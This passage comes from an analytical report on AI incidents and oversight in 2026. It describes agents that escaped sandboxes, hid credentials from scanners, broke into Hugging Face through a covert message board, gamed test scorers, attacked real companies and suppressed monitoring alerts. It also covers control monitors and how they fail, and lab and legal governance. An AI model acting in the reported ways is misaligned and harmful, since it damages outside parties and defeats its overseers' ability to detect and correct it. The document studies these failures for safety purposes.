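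This fault was much easier to find than GPT-4o's sycophancy, because a tester could have found it by typing the same request that users later typed. Kapoor and colleagues had already identified fake intimate images in 2024 as a use with considerable marginal risk. xAI ran the model itself and could change which requests it accepted, so the delay of about three weeks was probably due more to the company's choices than to technical difficulty. Withdrawing the feature also could not remove the copies that people had already made.

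### An agent that kept trying

A model can also do harm before a lab releases it, especially if it works for hours without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to staff for limited, monitored use.

In one test, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the challenge's rules called for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen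 the method and used it in their entries. The harm was slight, but OpenAI could not take the method back, just as a lab cannot take back published weights.

On another occasion, the model disguised a login credential so that an automated scanner wouldn't recognise it. It described this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI's existing controls checked one action at a time, so they could pass each step of a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole.

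OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that watches the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

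OpenAI presents the episode as a success for iterative deployment. That is partly fair, because limited use exposed faults while few people had access, and its tests had missed them. When OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, limited access had been back for several weeks without OpenAI seeing another serious breach by this model. But it had not extended its monitoring to all of its tests of dangerous skills, and that same day its staff were discovering what other agents had done.

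### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

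The agents got round both restrictions by misusing a shared service that supplied them with software. They left messages for each other there and used it to reach the internet, where they found login details that other people had exposed. They used these and some previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems and obtain a limited amount of private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

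#### Four chances to notice

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
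| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents that were using the software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service | They took it offline and blocked the known routes, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal credentials | They stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

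The first two warnings failed because the people who had them didn't stop the work or get the message to someone who would have stopped it. The agents were supposed to be hacking, so whoever made the June decision may have seen an alert about an agent scanning a network as an ordinary part of the test.

In July, the responders treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. They repaired the flaw they knew about, but the agents were still prone to look for another. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company came to regard the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. If the responders had seen it that way on 5 July, repairing the service would not have been enough reason to restart the test.

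The clearest warnings were in the agents' written reasoning. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, and some others refused to take part. Nobody saw these warnings in time because OpenAI had not connected its monitors to these tests, as its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

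#### Why the agents did it

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had no honest way to solve a task, and were unlikely to give up, kept looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI and METR describe the motive somewhat differently. In its summary, OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary motive. METR thinks the agents attacked mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out the secret answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI agrees that many of them persisted for this reason, and that the effort gained them nothing.

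The difference affects the remedy. Keeping the answers secret would do little if the agents already had them. But removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting that they are stuck, would address the motive METR found. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for help in such cases.

OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold. Ordinary customers were therefore at much less risk than the incident might suggest. But tests run without those protections need stronger containment than the product does.

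### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests.

In tests built by a partner company, Claude was told that it had no internet access and was asked to break into a fictional target, but a configuration error had left internet access on. One model attacked a real company with a name similar to the target's. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

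Anthropic's systems had not raised an alarm about any of the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August the company found a fourth, from January, among records that its first search had missed. According to the congressional letter, nothing in Anthropic's response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other case as serious.

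#### An explanation withdrawn

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points partway through the incident, with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

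Anthropic now blames two faults in the model as well as the open connection: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic's system cards had described milder forms of both, but its pre-release tests did not show that they could be this severe. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate the danger.

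Training may have contributed to the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including some that a model could pass by cheating. In some cases, monitors had flagged a faulty task but human reviewers had dismissed the flag as a false alarm. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, it broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated companies. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

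#### New rules for testers

Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside partners, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. It admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has asked partners to keep hacking tests off the internet by default, check the isolation before each test, confirm that every task has a solution, and monitor the agents as they work. The model should be told not to use the internet. If it is wrongly told that it has no access, it may conclude that whatever it finds online is part of the exercise.

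Monitoring also has a weakness that didn't appear in the OpenAI case. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But one kind that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

### The training pauses and OpenAI's new rules

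OpenAI had shut down all known work with the research model's family by 23 July, but six days later it found and stopped one more version. In August it slowed development more widely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reported that, on models it meant to release, the company paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

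OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the work if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, the test had continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI also made it compulsory to monitor the model's reasoning in training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### September

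On 20 September, a model in training exploited an error in OpenAI's network settings and reached the live internet. The new system's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet.

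Detection had therefore improved greatly, but containment failed again less than a month after OpenAI published its plan to strengthen it. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* adds that OpenAI isolated the model and encrypted its weights. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses. Around the end of the month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

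OpenAI has also replayed the July activity with its new monitors switched on, and they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is a limited test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the July incident to improve the monitors' detection of that kind of behaviour. The September escape is a better test, since nobody had designed the monitors around it. But it is a single case, and any escape the monitors missed might not have been reported.

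#### November

OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a 9 November post announcing Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the system can stop a research task from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop mechanism is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own.

Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release. Training environments for frontier models no longer have access to the live internet, and several separate barriers surround each sandbox. OpenAI also asks for safety cases with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors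 every internal use that involves tools.

If the monitors take 15 minutes, as they did in September, the responders use their full 30 minutes, and the switch takes 35 seconds, OpenAI would stop an escaped agent after about 46 minutes. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than a day to get into Hugging Face, but it would be too slow for an attack that takes ten minutes. This may be why OpenAI wants to automate shutdowns in the most serious cases.

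OpenAI staff who work with a model internally can still give it broader access to the internet, the company's code and its internal systems. The ban on live internet access in training doesn't protect against misbehavior during this internal use, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

### What the published accounts leave out

The public learned about the message board, and about the team that had seen it in May, because a break-in followed. If the repair of 5 July had held, those warnings might never have come out. Apart from any legal duty to report them, labs seldom have to publish failures they catch in time, so outsiders can't tell how often a similar warning is followed by no harm. Some failures become public through a company's own reports, as the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's misuse classifiers did.

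The companies also write most of the accounts of these cases. Their reports include many embarrassing details, which makes them more believable, but outsiders can't see what they omit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's 37-page report with the 91 pages that METR and Redwood Research published the same day about a much narrower period.

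Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for that independent report. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, though METR says the report discloses any important removals. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement excluded, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its planned remedies. The report therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did in July, but it can't confirm who at OpenAI knew what in May and June.

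METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. It has since called for independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, along with access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information.

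The early warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Suppose OpenAI's research systems produce 200 alerts a month like the one of 27 June, and one of them is serious (both numbers are invented). Staff who let every test continue would be right 99.5% of the time, and each decision would look reasonable on the day. Pausing for 30 minutes at every alert would take up 100 hours of testing a month, which is a modest amount of time to lose to prevent a break-in at another company. So the responders' judgement may have been sensible for a single alert, but it was not sensible to have a rule that left the decision to them.

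The same problem limits what labs can learn from the GPT-4o case. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers dislike an update that later turns out to be fine. If this is common, a lab that held back every update its testers complained about would release very little, so it would need to learn which complaints predict trouble.

### Warning, delay and remedy

Companies could usually stop the immediate problem within about a day of deciding to act. Most of the delay came before that decision, or before anyone had looked.

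| Case | Earliest known warning | Delay | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expert testers felt before launch that something was off | Four days from the start of the rollout to the start of the rollback | Faults of behaviour can block a launch |
| Grok | Press reports in August 2025 of fake nude videos | About five months, or three weeks from the surge in December | Limits on editing pictures of real people |
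| OpenAI's long-running model | Misbehaviour that monitored internal use revealed | Not published | Monitoring of whole tasks, with power to pause them |
| Hugging Face | A team at OpenAI saw the message board in late May | About eight weeks until OpenAI stopped the test | Compulsory monitoring, and a pause unless staff can show the alarm is false |
| Anthropic's tests | Milder forms of the same faults in system cards, but no alert | Up to seven months from incident to discovery | Checked isolation, solvable tasks and live monitoring |
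| OpenAI's September escape | An automatic alert | 15 minutes to the alert, and three more until a person reviewed it | No live internet in frontier training, and a central off switch |

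## Who reviews a launch and who can stop it

In June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the agents' message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Such an alert helps only if it reaches someone with the authority and willingness to halt the work. Labs, non-profits and governments have set up various reviewers for this purpose, and the first review can happen before anyone has thought of a product.

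### Reviewing the research

Researchers in biosecurity and cybersecurity routinely handle findings that could hurt people, and both fields have customs for publishing them. AI research advanced too quickly to develop similar ones. Partnership on AI, in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, made six recommendations, two for each group that handles a paper:

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Disclose more in papers; make it normal to discuss what could follow from the work |
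| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier in a project; commend people who identify bad ones |
| Conferences and journals | Make engagement with consequences part of peer review; review papers separately according to their risk |

The advice to research leaders probably matters most. An early review can still change what a team builds, but by the time a conference receives a paper, the work is done and the paper may already be online. Commending researchers who report a danger helps because reporting it may delay their own publication.

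Conferences can penalize researchers by rejecting their papers, but only those who want to publish there. A lab that keeps its training methods secret does not submit them for review.

Under Partnership on AI's deployment guidance, a developer picks one of three classes of model, from narrow tools such as music generators to frontier models, and one of four types of release: open access, hosted or API access, closed development, or a research release, which demonstrates an idea and would need much more work to become a product. The recommended practices depend on the combination. For a narrow model with open weights, Partnership on AI wants developers at least to have a process for deciding when not to release a model. It also asks for safety features that users can't easily remove. Developers of open-weight language models would struggle to provide these, since users can train away a model's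 refusals.

Partnership on AI describes closed development as a period before "any potential public availability". That description fits Anthropic's Model 2 less well than it fits a product being prepared for release, because Anthropic had no plans to release the model.

### Sign-off at three labs

Suppose OpenAI had built Larch, the invented model that is good at attacking known software flaws. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework, four groups would deal with it:

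| Task | Who does it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Technical staff, sometimes with outside testers | Measure dangerous skills and report on capabilities and safeguards |
| Advice | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff | Judge whether Larch is High or Critical and recommend what to do |
| Decision | The chief executive, or someone he designates | Accept or reject the advice |
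| Oversight | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Demand information and reverse the decision |

If the advisers rate Larch High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, it needs them during development as well.

The people who know most about Larch therefore can't stop it. OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisers and can decide without them. The board can overrule the leaders, but it sees Larch late and depends on what the company tells it. The board's committee gained some independent authority in October 2025. When OpenAI restructured that month, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the framework's requirements.

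Google DeepMind starts its reviews earlier. Its Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations, as well as products, against the company's AI Principles. A second council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future AGI. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the first council's work as evaluating and advising, and does not mention a power to refuse a launch. One of the first council's two chairs is the chief operating officer. This gives the council influence over the rest of the company, but it also means that someone responsible for running the business helps judge whether a project should go ahead.

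Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, in force since February 2026, relies heavily on Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these every few months, covering models in internal use as well as products, so outsiders can examine its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) published a review of what the February report said about AI automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report in the ways its revised review anticipated. An outside reviewer can thus get Anthropic to rewrite an argument, which is more than outsiders can usually do, but can't make the company withdraw a model.

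### A threshold and a safety case

A threshold bases a decision on a test result. Astra's score in virology troubleshooting, for example, counted towards its High rating. The rule is simple, and a lab that fixed it in advance will find it hard to get around. But a model that scores just below the threshold may be nearly as dangerous as one that scores just above it, and the lab doesn't have to explain why the lower score is safe enough.

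A safety case requires a lab to state a claim, such as "our staff can safely use this model to write code", and to give its reasons for believing the claim and the evidence for each reason. A critic can then say which step fails.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research gives an idea of how the steps fit together. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developers:

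- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

If the last claim is false, the third loses most of its value, since staff may have seen no attempts only because the model hid them. This is a real concern with Astra, which hid most of its deliberate failures from a monitor when OpenAI told it to. A lab that checked only whether a score on the second claim passed a threshold would never have to consider this.

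The strength of the whole argument depends on how its claims fit together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four claims independently has a 90% chance of being true. If the model is safe only when all four are true, the argument has about a 66% chance of holding. If any one of them is enough, the chance of it failing is 1 in 10,000. Real claims are rarely independent, because a model that recognises tests and hides its reasoning could undermine several at once. A lab should therefore explain which claims are backups for others and which are essential.

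A weakness of safety cases is that the lab usually writes them. It chooses the evidence when it already has a product it wants to use or sell. A threshold set two years earlier is less vulnerable to this, but only if the lab doesn't change it.

The two methods can also conflict. In November, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time of the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning is meant to precede the danger. But if a company responds to every crossed threshold by arguing that the risk is still low, the thresholds have no effect, so it should decide beforehand whether the threshold or the argument takes precedence.

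### Models that never reach a launch

A review before launch comes too late to prevent harm from a model's earlier use inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposes rules for internal use, but only for the most advanced general-purpose models, because small specialised models rarely pose severe risks.

They expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. It would also help the leading company build its next model sooner and extend its lead. This was mostly a forecast at the time, but Anthropic's heavy use of Model 2 suggests it was reasonable.

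Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. A company might unknowingly use a scheming model, which covertly pursues its own goals, to do AI research or even safety research, where the model could gain access to more resources without anyone noticing. Or the company might, without outsiders knowing, become powerful enough to disrupt democratic institutions.

They make five recommendations to companies:

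1. Extend frontier safety frameworks to internal use, with tests for scheming before staff get the model.
2. Decide who may use the model and for what, with levels of access based on need.
3. Create a team and a separate board to oversee internal deployment.
4. Give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal use begins.
5. Plan with governments for an emergency.

The idea is to stack several imperfect protections, so that one may catch what another misses. Other dangerous industries already do something similar. Stix and colleagues looked at areas including pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, and found recurring requirements to assess risks, share safety information and limit access within an organisation, whether or not anything is sold to the public.

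It isn't clear who would make the proposed board independent. If the company appoints its members, the board will have much the same problem as OpenAI's advisory group. Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies to keep the project manageable and don't claim that companies are the best place to intervene.

Individual companies have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, and Anthropic waits 14 days before using a frontier model for research on more capable ones.

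There is also some evidence on how well internal controls work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a METR study of four AI companies, which concluded that the companies' models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", for example to acquire more computing power for their own ends. At Anthropic, an embedded red-teamer found overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that nobody monitored and monitors that were easy to fool. He also found that the models were very bad at key parts of the process, so they couldn't yet do meaningful damage. Two months after that account, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test with some safeguards switched off. METR studied a different situation, but the break-in suggests that a company shouldn't rely on its models' incompetence for long.

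Outside testers usually arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests at that point couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and testers can't find out by prompting a model whether the company's monitors cover all the places where it runs.

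### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the February 2026 version and no longer commits to pausing if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Its main reason was that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe.

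Critics answer that the exception covers the situation for which people wanted the pledge. A company with a long lead can pause without losing much, so it hardly needs to promise to do so. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, and the new policy no longer rules that out.

The example of Larch and its rival supports part of each argument. As Anthropic would say, holding back after the rival has released does more harm than good. But each lab's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do, so if one lab withdraws a believable pledge, the other could become less willing to wait, even if the first lab would never have had to honour the pledge.

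Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, announced in November, shows that a company can still pause without having pledged to, though it can also end such a pause whenever it likes.

#### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

One of the thresholds still in Anthropic's policy concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. In the autumn, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using unpublished test scores, other internal data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI.

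Employees using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Programmers in METR's earlier trial badly misjudged their own speed, so that estimate deserves little weight. The test scores are better evidence, although higher scores don't necessarily mean more danger.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the company had already crossed the threshold, in her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy. Her opinion has no formal effect, because Anthropic applies the policy to itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

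Readers can't easily settle the question for themselves. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason for redacting the evidence, and it would apply to almost any study of the subject. The public then has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

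### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators at his company "employee-like access". Both companies had begun to do so by December, but on rather different terms.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while having other significant business with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as one requirement for an evaluator, which includes holding no shares in the company.

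METR followed on 15 October. Six of its staff received office space, company laptops and access to internal systems. They work apart from METR's other researchers, even those with separate Anthropic projects, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval, while those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

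A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will look for subversion, and METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes Goodfire's role but thinks it sounds like contract work.

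The arrangements with METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI show the difference most clearly:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
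| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; if others get in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic can redact a few categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can say publicly that redactions go too far | Apollo can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

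Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

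Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is pleased that the programme exists and that OpenAI chose credible partners, but he agrees that the programme falls short of the September pledge.

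The missing Slack messages matter because an evaluator who could read them might have come across the warning from the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May. An evaluator who has to choose records and staff in advance must already have some idea where the problem is.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and, as far as the published terms show, could end the arrangement. METR has no power to stop a launch. Its strongest sanction is to publish, which could be very embarrassing for a company that has advertised its openness.

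Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. So far, outsiders can see only the evaluators' access. Apollo's four months end around mid-March 2027, and nobody knows yet how either company will treat an evaluator who advises it to stop something profitable.

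Evaluators also need an income. Most are small non-profits. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on the lack of a viable business model for them. If labs pay evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. Funding them through a levy on all labs, and having someone other than the labs choose the evaluator, would weaken that reason, but it would need a law or an agreement that the companies have not made.

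### Staff who speak to outsiders

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders don't have the evidence to determine who is right.

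Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. If employees stay silent, an embedded evaluator has only the records it knows to ask for.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the most serious risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR or Apollo, so an employee who confides in one would have to rely on other laws or a promise from the employer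 for protection.

### What the law requires

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company writes it into the framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a careful lab a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does cover some activity before a launch, because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

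#### Reporting incidents

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control of a model or theft of its weights if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

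The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so that incident would probably have to qualify under the rule about deception, and lawyers could argue about whether it did. In early October, OpenAI reported a case that seems closer to fitting that rule. The company had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

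New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. That will help officials respond, but it would have made little difference at Hugging Face, because OpenAI announced its part in the attack a day after discovering it. The long delay came before the discovery, when the deadline would not yet have started. A rule about what companies must monitor might shorten that kind of delay.

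#### Powers to block a release

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, adds audits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported when the risks were less clear. He now thinks transparency isn't enough and wants mandatory outside testing of the largest models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. He thinks the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

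Amodei acknowledges the objections that regulators often lack the information to make such decisions well, and that officials could abuse the power to favour their political friends. In response, he proposes limiting the power to the four dangers and adding protections against arbitrary decisions. Large companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones, so it isn't entirely against Anthropic's interest.

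Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is less certain whether such laws cover a model used only inside the company. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. A few explicitly defined "deploy" to include internal use. In most, the word could be read broadly enough to include it, but that reading is only an argument until a regulator or court adopts it.

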